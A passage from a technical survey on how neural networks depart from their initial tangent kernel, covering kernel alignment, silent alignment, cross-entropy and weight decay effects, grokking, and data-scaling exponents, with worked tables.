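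These 40 directions were strongly related to the labels. Baratin and colleagues measured the kernel's alignment with the labels after subtracting the mean from the gradients, so that a large constant direction could not dominate the result. The alignment rose throughout training and exceeded 0.5 for the weights of several intermediate layers. Neither effective rank nor alignment depends on the kernel's overall size, so its hundredfold growth cannot explain these changes. With a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.01, the effective rank was about three times as high after its initial drop, so the strength of the effect depends on the learning rate.

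In another experiment, Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. The kernel therefore aligns first with patterns that many examples share. A single alignment value for the whole training set can hide this.

Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, tested whether the kernel's growth alone could explain faster learning, without its change of shape. They trained a fully connected ReLU network to tell odd digits from even ones. They compared its training loss with that of its initial kernel, and with that of the initial kernel scaled up from the start to the size of the final one. The scaled kernel learned more slowly than the network. This is good evidence that the change of shape matters, although the kernel's size did not rise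 steadily and may at times have exceeded its final value.

They also varied the strength of the effect in a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images by dividing the network's output by a factor γ, so that the output scale α is 1/γ. At γ = 1 the kernel barely changed. At larger γ the kernel aligned sooner and more strongly, and the loss fell faster.

For two-layer ReLU networks trained on N randomly labelled examples, Shan and Bordelon calculate that the part of the kernel due to the output weights initially grows about N/2 times as fast along the labels as in an average direction, while the part due to the hidden weights grows equally in all directions. The derivation assumes that no unit switches on or off, and simulations matched its results well.

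With several classes, each output has its own kernel, and in a nonlinear network these kernels come to differ. Shan and Bordelon found that each kernel aligned more with the labels of its own class than with the labels of other classes, both in a fully connected network on MNIST and in a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The summed-output approximation described earlier uses a single kernel for all classes, so it cannot capture these differences.

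### Silent alignment

If the starting weights are small, the kernel can finish turning before the loss has visibly moved. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. It is easiest to see in the two-layer linear network with whitened data, meaning that the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Let the target be β·x, where β has length 1. While the output is still small, c is close to β and the equations reduce to

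da/dt = Wβ, d(Wβ)/dt = a.

The sum a + Wβ grows like eᵗ and the difference a − Wβ shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. After a time of order 1, the two vectors are therefore nearly equal, however small they were at the start. The other components of W do not grow. Once a and Wβ are much larger than those components, the kernel is close to

|a|² xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′.

It is twice as strong along β as in any other direction, and from then on only its size changes.

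The table shows the exact solution for a network that starts with zero output, |a|² = ε and WᵀW = εI, where ε = 0.001. When the network has learnt a share r of the target, the kernel's strength along β is 2√(ε² + r²).

| Time | Share of target learnt | Loss remaining | Strength along β, relative to start | Strength along β, relative to other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
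| 0.44 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 98% | 10 | 1.82 |
| 2.7 | 10% | 81% | 100 | 1.98 |
| 3.8 | 50% | 25% | 500 | 2.00 |
| 6.1 | 99% | 0.01% | 990 | 2.00 |

When the loss has fallen by 2%, the kernel has already completed 82% of its turn. It then grows another hundredfold while its shape changes little. The gap between the two phases widens slowly as ε decreases. Dividing ε by 100 delays the fall in the loss by about 2.3 units of time.

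### Regression with the final kernel

After silent alignment, the trained network computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues prove this for any network whose kernel changes direction while it is small and then changes only in scale. During the first phase, the kernel is too small to move the outputs much. In the second, it equals the final kernel Θ_∞ multiplied by a growing number g(t). If we measure time by the integral of g, the outputs obey the frozen-kernel equation with Θ_∞ in place of Θ₀. Training therefore ends at the prediction of kernel regression with Θ_∞, apart from an error that vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

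Linear networks are a poor test of this result, because Atanasov and colleagues show that regression with a linear network's kernel gives the same function whichever point in training the kernel is taken from. For a nonlinear test, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel aligned by about step 50, but its size and the loss began to change only at about step 300. Regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's test predictions, while regression with the initial kernel did not. The final kernel also did much better than the initial one at reproducing the predictions of a wide residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images.

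The effect is weaker without whitening, however, and few people whiten their images. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the input–label correlation points along Σβ instead of β. The kernel turns towards Σβ first, then towards β while the loss is falling. Suppose two input directions have variances 9 and 1 and the target depends equally on both. Then Σβ lies about 6° from the high-variance direction and β lies 45° from it, so the kernel has to turn about 39° during the main phase of learning.

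Atanasov and colleagues varied the degree of whitening for a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The less whitened the images were, the longer alignment took and the less accurately the final kernel reproduced the network. Even on unwhitened images, the final kernel was much more accurate than the initial one.

Depth also weakens the separation between alignment and the fall in the loss. In a linear network with L layers of weights, the kernel ends L times as strong along β as in other directions, so it turns more as L grows. But with three or more layers, alignment and the fall in the loss both take a time that grows like σ^(2−L), where σ is the scale of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore no longer separate the two phases, although alignment still came first in simulations. With several outputs, separation requires the slowest target to align before the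 network starts to fit the fastest one. In a four-layer linear network trained on ten classes of digits, alignment did not clearly come before the fall in the loss.

### Outputs that agree because both are near zero

Small starting weights can make a network seem to follow its initial kernel when it does not. At time 1.5 in the table, the network has learnt 1% of the target and its linearisation has learnt 0.3%. The gap is only 0.7% of the initial error, so the two would agree to within a tolerance of 1% of that error, even though the kernel is already ten times as strong along β as at the start. The relative gap, which is the measure recommended earlier, is 70% and so detects the difference.

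The problem gets worse with depth. For a network with L layers and starting weights of scale σ, Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the relative change in the gradients per relative change in the loss grows like σ^(−L) at the start of training. Halving all the starting weights of a four-layer network would thus make the gradients change 16 times as fast relative to the loss. For two-layer ReLU networks on well-separated data, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that if the weights start at scale ε, the outputs stay of order ε for a time proportional to log(1/ε), while the units turn towards directions that depend on the data.

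This probably does not explain the 140 batches that Vyas and colleagues reported, because their refitted models showed no improvement in the kernel during that period.

### The kernel's path at infinite width

For wide nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, calculate the kernel's whole path with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. They take the mean-field scaling and divide the output by a constant γ₀:

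f(x) = (1/(γ₀n)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)),

where hᵢ is the input to unit i of the last hidden layer. The learning rate grows in proportion to γ₀²n, so the loss starts to fall at the same speed for every γ₀. This one parameter sets the strength of feature learning. As γ₀ approaches zero the kernel stops changing, and at γ₀ = 1 the network behaves as it does under the maximal-update parameterisation. A network in the NTK parameterisation with output scale α has γ₀ = 1/(α√n).

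The tangent kernel is a sum over layers, in which each term multiplies a kernel of activations by a kernel of backpropagated gradients. At infinite width, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, and these kernels are averages over it. But the distribution also depends on the kernels, because they determine how past errors have changed each unit's input. To compute the kernels, one therefore starts with a guess, samples many units, recomputes the kernels from the sample and repeats until they stop changing.

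In the two-layer linear case with whitened data, the theory has a simple solution. When the network has fitted a length r of the label vector, its kernel along the labels has grown by the factor

√(1 + γ₀²r²).

The previous table uses this formula with γ₀ = 1/ε. The kernel starts to change noticeably when γ₀r approaches 1, so when this happens depends on progress rather than time, as in the earlier example f = uv. The next table applies the formula to a label vector of length 1. Its last column uses the relative output gap.

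| γ₀ | Final growth along the labels | Progress when the kernel has grown 10% | Progress when the output gap reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | never | never |
| 1 | 41% | 46% of the target | never (peaks at 5%) |
| 10 | tenfold | 4.6% of the target | 9% of the target |

In the middle row, the kernel grows by 41% but the outputs stay fairly close, because much of the growth happens when little error remains.

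For deeper networks and small γ₀, the kernel's relative change is proportional to γ₀² times the number of layers. With α = 1, this is the ratio of depth to width found earlier. Bordelon and Pehlevan also show that this small-γ₀ approximation fails in a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, where only the full theory matched the actual loss and kernels.

The full theory closely matched a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. In a more realistic test, convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels had similar losses and kernels throughout training when γ₀ was the same, and a larger γ₀ made the kernel align faster. Comparing only two widths, one twice the other, is a limited check, and the derivation is not fully rigorous.

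The theory takes too much memory to forecast most real runs, because it needs matrices with one row for every pair of a training example and a time step. For 64,000 examples and 140 steps, one such matrix would take about 640 terabytes. In practice, it makes sense to compare runs at equal γ₀, since two networks with different widths but the same γ₀ should leave their initial kernels at about the same point.

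### A minimal quadratic model

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, offer a simpler account that covers several architectures at once. They consider a layer of interchangeable units, such as hidden units, convolutional channels or attention heads, and expand its output around zero weights. If the layer is smooth and a unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are zero, the leading term is always

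f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Tr[M A(x)], with M = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Here f₀(x) is the output at zero weights, wᵢ holds all the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends only on the architecture and the input. The earlier example f = a·w·x is a case with one unit. Since the gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2A(x)wᵢ, the tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = 4 Tr[A(x) A(x′) M].

The output and the kernel therefore depend on the same matrix M, and the network cannot learn without changing its kernel. Under gradient flow with squared error averaged over N examples,

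dM/dt = GM + MG, with G = (4/N) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) A(xⱼ).

G correlates the remaining errors with what the architecture can represent, as c did in the linear network. M grows exponentially along the eigenvectors of G with positive eigenvalues, until the errors that drive the growth disappear.

When the matrices A(xⱼ) share their eigenvectors and the features do not interact, each eigenvalue z of M follows a logistic curve, dz/dt = z(ρ − Cz), where ρ measures how strongly its feature correlates with the labels and C limits its growth. If two eigenvalues start at z = 0.001 with C = 1, and their features have ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the first reaches half its final size at time 6.9 and the second at 12.4. The kernel turns towards the first feature, then partly towards the second, and the loss falls in two steps with a plateau between them. The kernel may therefore change again after it seems to have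 settled during a plateau.

Ziyin and colleagues trained small perceptrons, convolutional layers and attention layers alongside their quadratic approximations, using gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The networks and their approximations agreed almost exactly at a starting scale of 0.01 but visibly diverged at 0.2. The quadratic model is therefore a guide to what happens after a small start, where the initial kernel is least useful, and is of little use for a wide network in the lazy regime. For attention, the model predicts that the early change comes from the value and output weights, since the query and key weights matter only at fourth order. The data were synthetic, and the theorem excludes ReLU units because of their kinks.

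### Telling growth from rotation

To find out which kind of change is under way, compare the kernel's strength along the labels with its average strength. On a fixed sample of N inputs with kernel matrix K, these are

yᵀKy / (yᵀy) and Tr(K) / N.

Recording both relative to their starting values, together with the kernel distance, separates the main cases.

| Kind of change | Average strength | Strength along labels | Kernel distance |
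|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | Rises | Rises by the same factor | Stays at 0 |
| Rotation towards the labels | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Both | Rises | Rises by a larger factor | Rises |
| Rotation unrelated to the labels | Any | Changes by the same factor as the average | Rises |

In silent alignment, the kernel's strength along the labels rises faster than its average strength while the loss is nearly flat, and then both grow together. If the average strength falls sharply in the first few steps, the learning rate is probably too high.

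The ratio of the two strengths is easier to interpret than the usual alignment score, which depends on the sample size. In the two-layer linear network on whitened data, alignment rises from 0.32 to 0.55 with 10 inputs and from 0.03 to 0.06 with 1,000. The ratio rises from 1 to 1.8 with 10 inputs and from 1 to 2.0 with 1,000.

The kernel has rotated towards the labels only if its alignment with them has risen from its starting value. A high value alone is not enough, because clusters of points that match the classes can produce one, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) illustrates, and the initial kernel may already reflect such clusters. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) found on real datasets that the labels lay mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues throughout training, even in networks whose features hardly changed. If one class is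 much larger than the other, or the kernel has a large constant direction, both the kernel and the labels should be centred before alignment is measured.

Training the linearised network again, with its learning rate multiplied by g(t) at each step, can show how much of the output gap comes from growth alone. Here g(t) is the average strength at time t divided by its initial value. If the kernel has only grown, the retrained network should follow the original network closely, and any large gap that remains is due to rotation. The test works only while the increased learning rate stays below the linearised network's critical rate. If the kernel grows a hundredfold, as in VGG19, the increased rate will often exceed that limit unless the original learning rate was very low.

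## Cross-entropy, weight decay and divergence late in training

A very wide network can follow its initial kernel for thousands of steps and still diverge from it later. Cross-entropy can cause this because only infinite outputs minimise it. Weight decay can also cause it, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes the large starting scale that made training lazy.

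### Outputs that never stop growing

With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the network's output. The loss is positive for every finite f and approaches zero only as yf goes to infinity. The same is true with more classes if the labels are one-hot, meaning that they give the correct class probability 1 and every other class 0. Under square loss, the outputs stop changing once they reach the labels.

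The growth is slow, however. For a frozen kernel with value Θ and one example with label +1, gradient flow from f = 0 gives df/dt = Θ/(1 + e^f), and the solution satisfies

f + e^f = 1 + Θt.

For large t, f is about ln(Θt), so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the output.

The earlier network f = uv, which starts at u = s and v = 0, shows how this affects a kernel that can change. Its kernel is √(s⁴ + 4f²) under any loss, so it grows as long as the output does. In the table, time is t multiplied by the initial kernel s², so that all three networks start learning at the same speed.

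| s² | Kernel growth by time 1,000 | Time when the kernel has grown 10% | Total growth under square loss, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,850% | 0.5 | 124% |
| 10 | 78% | 11 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 8 billion | 0.02% |

With cross-entropy, the kernel eventually grows without limit in every row. But at s² = 100 it has grown by only 10% at time 8 billion, when the loss is about 10⁻¹⁰. For a target of 1 this network has κ = 1/s², while in a network of width n in the NTK parameterisation κ scales as 1/√n. If the comparison carries over to such networks, the time before the kernel changes noticeably grows exponentially with √n. This is only a heuristic, but it would explain why Lee and colleagues saw close agreement in a wide network trained on MNIST with cross-entropy for a limited time.

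### Departure at any finite width

In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove by contradiction that fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width diverge from their initial tangent kernel when they learn two classes under gradient flow.

Under cross-entropy loss, the tangent kernel cannot stay close to the infinite-width NTK forever. Suppose it did. The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the infinite-width NTK is positive on distinct training inputs, so the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel would also stay above some positive number. Every part of the error would then keep shrinking, and the loss would fall towards zero. Cross-entropy approaches zero only if the outputs on the training examples grow without bound, which requires some weights to grow without bound too. In these architectures the kernel would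 grow with those weights, so it could not stay close to a fixed kernel.

Writing Θ* for the infinite-width NTK and N for the number of training examples, the theorem states that for some pair of inputs

sup over t of |Θₜ(x, x′) − Θ*(x, x′)| ≥ λ₀ / (2N²).

The right-hand side does not contain the width, so no finite width can make the departure arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the earlier theorems on wide networks, which let the width grow at a fixed training time, whereas Yu and colleagues let the training time grow at a fixed width. The table above shows both effects. The kernel's growth by time 1,000 shrinks towards zero as s² increases, but at any given s² the kernel eventually moves away from its initial value.

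The departure that the theorem guarantees can be tiny. If the two-image kernel with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 were the infinite-width NTK, the lower bound would be 0.0125, or about 0.25% of the kernel's diagonal entries. With 60,000 examples, the bound is λ₀ divided by 7.2 billion. The theorem therefore rules out perfect agreement for all time but does not show that the disagreement ever matters in practice.

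The experiments show larger changes. Yu and colleagues placed six training points evenly around a circle, gave them alternating labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points kept growing in magnitude, and the kernel kept moving away from its initial values. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones for 100,000 epochs. The kernel values they tracked at three selected points also kept drifting.

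Yu and colleagues compared different widths only at initialisation, so these runs do not show how width affects when a network departs from its initial tangent kernel. The kernel appears to grow without limit in the plots, but they leave open whether it does and how fast it grows.

### Keeping the outputs finite

If infinite outputs cause the departure, making the best outputs finite should prevent it. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves this for two ways of making them finite.

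Adding a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², to the loss makes the output settle at a finite value. For a single example with a frozen kernel of value 1 and β = 0.01, that value is about 3.4, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 97%. Targets that give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing, also keep the best output finite. With target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the best output is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

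In both cases, for smooth nonlinearities and large enough width n, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most

C (log n)^c / √n

at all times and for all inputs, with high probability. The exponent c depends only on the architecture. With the penalty, this holds even for one-hot labels.

The proof for the penalty puts a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the penalised loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The network's curvature can contribute negative eigenvalues, but only of order (log n)^c/√n. The curvature of cross-entropy contributes none, because the loss is convex in the outputs, and the penalty adds β in every direction. In a wide enough network, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore at least β/2, so the gradient shrinks exponentially and the weights move only a finite distance in total.

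This guarantee requires a wider network as the penalty gets weaker. The constants in the proof make C grow like 1/β³ for small β, so halving β multiplies C by about eight. Keeping the same bound would then take about 64 times the width, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Label smoothing keeps the predicted probability p away from 0 and 1. This matters because the earlier theorem of Chizat and colleagues covering all training times requires a loss whose curvature in the outputs stays above a positive number. For two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy is p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. The proof's lower limit on the probabilities is very small, though. With an initial loss of 0.69 and a smallest target probability of 0.05, it is e^(−0.69/0.05), or about one in a million, and the required width grows as this limit falls.

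With label smoothing and an ordinary softmax, which turns a list of outputs into probabilities, the theorem guarantees agreement only for the probabilities and for the outputs after subtracting their mean. Adding the same number to every output doesn't change the cross-entropy, so nothing in the loss keeps the mean output from drifting.

The kernel's behaviour also depends on whether it is computed before or after the softmax. On a small one-dimensional problem with three classes, the kernel of the outputs before the softmax stayed constant, while the kernel of the probabilities changed. Because the softmax is nonlinear, the gradients of the probabilities change as the probabilities move, even if the outputs before the softmax are almost linear in the network's weights.

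The paper then repeats the MNIST task of Yu and colleagues with a four-layer network and tracks the kernel value for each of three images paired with itself.

| Training | Kernel values during training |
|---|---|
| One-hot labels, no penalty | Keep growing |
| Label smoothing, no penalty | Settle, after a clear move away from the start |
| Penalty with β = 0.01 | Almost constant, even at fairly low width |

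The middle row is consistent with the theory, since smoothing may need a much wider network than this one. The kernel's values for images paired with themselves measure its size but can miss a change in which images count as similar, so the last row is weaker evidence of a constant kernel than it looks. Still, the results narrow Yu and colleagues' advice against using the tangent kernel to study classification. Their objection applies to long training on one-hot labels with nothing to limit the growth of the weights.

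### Weight decay and the time (1/λ) ln α

Ordinary weight decay adds ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ now stands for the strength of the decay, and so pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) analyses training with weak decay and large starting weights. The starting weights are αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector and the large factor α multiplies the weights rather than the output. The analysis assumes that the initial output is zero and that the network is smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by a number a multiplies the output by a^q for some fixed q.

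Under gradient flow, such a network quickly fits the training data and then keeps computing the initial kernel's solution until close to the time

T = (1/λ) ln α.

Soon after T, the network's weights come close to a stationary point of a different problem, that of fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. The theorem is exact in the limit of large α, where the change takes up a vanishing share of the total training time and so looks like a sudden jump.

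The delay arises because the decay shrinks the weights without turning them. At time t they are about a·θ̄, with a = αe^(−λt). If δ is the small displacement of θ/a from θ̄, then

f(x) ≈ a^q ∇f(x; θ̄) · δ.

While a^q is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the labels, so the first-order expansion stays accurate. At time T, a has fallen to 1. From then on, fitting the labels requires a δ that is no longer small, and the expansion fails.

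Before T, the kernel shrinks in proportion to a^(2q−2), while its shape stays almost the same. With q = 2 and α = 10, it shrinks a hundredfold before the network leaves the kernel solution. Kernel distance does not measure this change in size, but the relative change in the kernel reaches 99%. Unlike in the usual lazy regime, the weights also move most of the way to zero.

The next table gives T for some sample values, and the corresponding number of steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

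| Starting scale α | Decay λ | T | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 69,000 | 690,000 |

Dividing λ by ten makes the delay ten times as long, but multiplying α by ten only adds a fixed amount. Lyu and colleagues tested the second row's settings by training a model on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The training loss fell within about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula therefore predicts a delay of the right order of magnitude but too short by a factor of about four, which is not surprising because the formula is a large-α limit and α was only 10.

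The kernel solution fails on this task because it fills every missing entry with zero. The late solution favours low-rank matrices, and a multiplication table has rank 1.

Leaving the kernel regime can also reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network whose output is always linear in the input. It first reaches the kernel solution, which spreads weight over many input features, and later moves to a solution that concentrates weight on a few. When only three of 100,000 features determined the label, test accuracy jumped to 100% late in training. On another dataset, where the correct rule used many features, test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

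Weight decay has little effect in the first 140 batches of an ordinary run. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, it shrinks the weights by only about 6%.

### Why the two penalties have opposite effects

The penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² holds the weights near the point where the Taylor expansion is accurate. Decay towards zero moves them away from that point and into a region where the network is less linear, which undoes the effect of the large starting weights. The loss of linearity shows in the criterion κ, which is proportional to a^(−q) for a homogeneous network with zero output, where a is the scale of the weights. As a falls from α to 1, κ for a network newly initialised at the current scale rises by a factor of α^q. If q = 2, α = 10 and κ = 1 at a = 1, it rises from 0.01 to 1.

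The proof in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* does not hold for ordinary weight decay because it requires a penalty that is zero at the start of training. The paper also cites a result of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, in the infinite-width limit, gradient flow with decay towards zero eventually makes the network output zero for every input. Increasing the width therefore does not keep the kernel description accurate if the decay strength stays fixed and training continues long enough.

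### Grokking as a late exit from the kernel

Grokking is the jump in test accuracy that can come long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022 in networks that learned modular arithmetic. Lyu and colleagues reproduced it with a two-layer ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of all pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million. A larger initialisation scale or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

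Grokking does not require weight decay, however. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced it with plain gradient descent and no decay in a two-layer network that learned arithmetic modulo 23. The total size of the weights rose during training, so a theory based on shrinking weights cannot explain this case. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial kernel and learns useful features only later.

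On this account, grokking occurs only if training starts in the lazy regime and the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the labels. The training set must also be large enough for a network that learns features to generalise, but too small for the initial kernel to do so.

Their main example satisfies all three. The target is a quadratic function of one direction in a D-dimensional input. The initial kernel's eigenvalues are of order 1/D for linear functions but only 1/D² for quadratic ones, so kernel regression needs about D² examples. A network that learns the direction needs only about D. For D = 100, ignoring constants, grokking is possible between 100 and 10,000 examples. In the experiment, the network first used linear functions, which cannot help on this task, and the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to align with the target's direction and the test loss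 fell.

Kumar and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Output scale.** With the learning rate divided by α² to compensate, a larger output scale α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it.
- **Initial alignment.** Poorer alignment lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because it forced the network to learn features.
- **Labels taken from the kernel.** They replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix. With the top eigenvector the network generalised at once, with the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

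Changing the output scale also controlled the delay on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with AdamW. This is good evidence that a lazier start delays generalisation, but it does not establish that the kernel was still unchanged when test accuracy rose. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for the length of the delay.

Later theory has made parts of the account rigorous. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that training can converge quickly to the kernel solution and then drift slowly towards the feature-learning one. The paper treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up this drift, and notes that without decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division into an early kernel-like stage and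 a late feature-learning stage.

### Kernels that move before the jump

In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) tracked the tangent kernel in image classifiers that grokked. The kernel moved significantly away from its initial state well before test performance jumped, so these direct measurements do not support the idea that the jump marks the moment when a network leaves its kernel. Manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the groups of activations that belong to different classes, did change sharply at the time of the jump. It showed no such change when generalisation was not delayed.

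*Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s among a few chosen inputs is even or odd. In each network, the layers before the last improved gradually throughout the apparent plateau, while the last layer adapted faster and fitted the training examples. On this view, test accuracy stays low because the last layer is biased towards the training data rather than because the features are frozen.

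The study's kernel measure covers only the last layer's part of the tangent kernel, so it cannot show when the network stops following the full initial kernel. But the earlier layers improve steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a long lazy phase that ends suddenly. The study also re-examines a well-known example of grokking on a small sample of MNIST and attributes it to an unusual training set-up that damaged the features in the early epochs. Kumar and colleagues had used MNIST grokking of this kind as one of their tests, so this weakens that part of their evidence.

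Two further experiments suggest why the kernel can change without visible benefit. Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, found that the kernel's eigenfunctions gave misleading features while the network was overfitting, and that the top eigenfunctions matched the relevant inputs only later. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that useful features can also form before accuracy improves. In networks trained with an added preference for the task's true structure, activations for unseen examples began to group by class thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped.

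Accuracy can lag behind such changes because it depends only on which output is highest. Suppose the score for the correct class rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the kernel changes, while a wrong class keeps a score of 0.8. The prediction stays wrong until 80% of the change is complete. Flat test accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network still follows its initial kernel, and a late jump in accuracy does not show when it stopped. Kumar and colleagues found that a lazy start can delay generalisation, but this can be true even if the kernel has been changing for most of the delay.

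## Using a kernel from later or pretrained weights

When the initial kernel no longer describes a network, a kernel computed at other weights may. Those weights can come from partway through the same training run, from its end (which gives the after-kernel), or from pre-training on another task. Such kernels usually predict much better than the initial one, but computing either of the first two requires training the network beforehand.

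### Switching to linearised training partway

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20 normally for some number of epochs, linearised it at the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearised model from then on. Switching after three to four epochs cut the final test error to about a third of the error with the initial kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training.

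These results make the later kernels look somewhat better than they are. The linearised model keeps what the network had already learnt, and each linearised run stopped where its test error was lowest. The learning rate also dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 at the switch, and a lower rate often reduces test error by itself.

Fort and colleagues also copied the linearised model's final weights back into the original network, a wide residual network. The linearised model had improved, but the network's accuracy did not improve at all. The new weights helped only the linearised model, so copying them back is not a shortcut for finishing the network's training.

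### Very small learning rates

A network can outperform its linearisation because its width is finite or because its learning rate is high. To separate the two causes, Fort and colleagues copied the network at various epochs and trained each copy at a rate of 0.001, the lowest at which it converged within 1,000 epochs. They compared each copy's test error with that of a model linearised at the same epoch.

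Copies from the first few epochs still beat the linearised models, so tiny steps alone do not make a network equivalent to its kernel at that stage. For later copies the gap disappeared, at about the same epoch as the error barrier described earlier, and a fixed kernel then did about as well as slow training. Ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.1 still did better than either until the switch at 30 to 90 epochs, so its advantage until then came mainly from the high learning rate.

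The comparison uses only final test errors, so the slow copies and the linearised models may still have produced different outputs.

### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at one training-set size can mislead, because the better model at 1,000 examples may be the worse one at 100,000. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured test error at many sizes n and fitted the curve

error = A (1/n + c)^p.

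A larger exponent p makes the curve fall faster, and the offset c lets the curve level off. The table adds exponents for other widths, training settings and kernels to the three given earlier. All the exponents are for classifying dogs versus horses with the Myrtle CNN.

| Model | Exponent p |
|---|---|
| Initial kernel | 0.185 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 |
| Network, width 64, learning rate 4.0 | 0.307 |
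| Network, width 16 | 0.276 |
| Network, width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Network, learning rate three times higher | 0.333 |
| Network, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Network, learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| Network, full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 |
| Network, no momentum | 0.310 |
| Kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images | 0.103 |
| Kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 |

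Small differences in this table may not mean much, since each exponent comes from a three-parameter fit to a limited number of sizes. But every network trained at a practical learning rate has an exponent of at least 0.26, and no kernel has an exponent above 0.22. The order was the same on SVHN, with 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.19 for the initial kernel. Adding the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion at the starting weights did not close the gap.

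The exception is the network trained at a learning rate 1,000 times lower, whose exponent fell between those of the two kernels. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether the network's better exponent disappears entirely under gradient flow.

### What a gap in exponents means

Suppose all three models have an error of 10% with 1,000 images, and c is zero, so each error falls as a pure power of n.

| Model | Error at 64,000 images | Error at 1 million | Images needed for 1% error |
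|---|---|---|---|
| Network (0.307) | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.8 million |
| Infinite-width NTK (0.213) | 4.1% | 2.3% | 50 million |
| Initial kernel (0.185) | 4.6% | 2.8% | 254 million |

At 64,000 images, the infinite-width NTK's error is only 1.3 percentage points higher than the network's, but the NTK needs about 27 times as much data as the network to reach 1% error. Even if the NTK's error at 1,000 images were 8% instead of 10%, the network would overtake it at about 11,000 images.

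Real curves are flatter than this because c is not zero. The network's measured error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average exponent of 0.267. The last column therefore illustrates how exponents work and is not a forecast for this task.

### Kernels from trained networks

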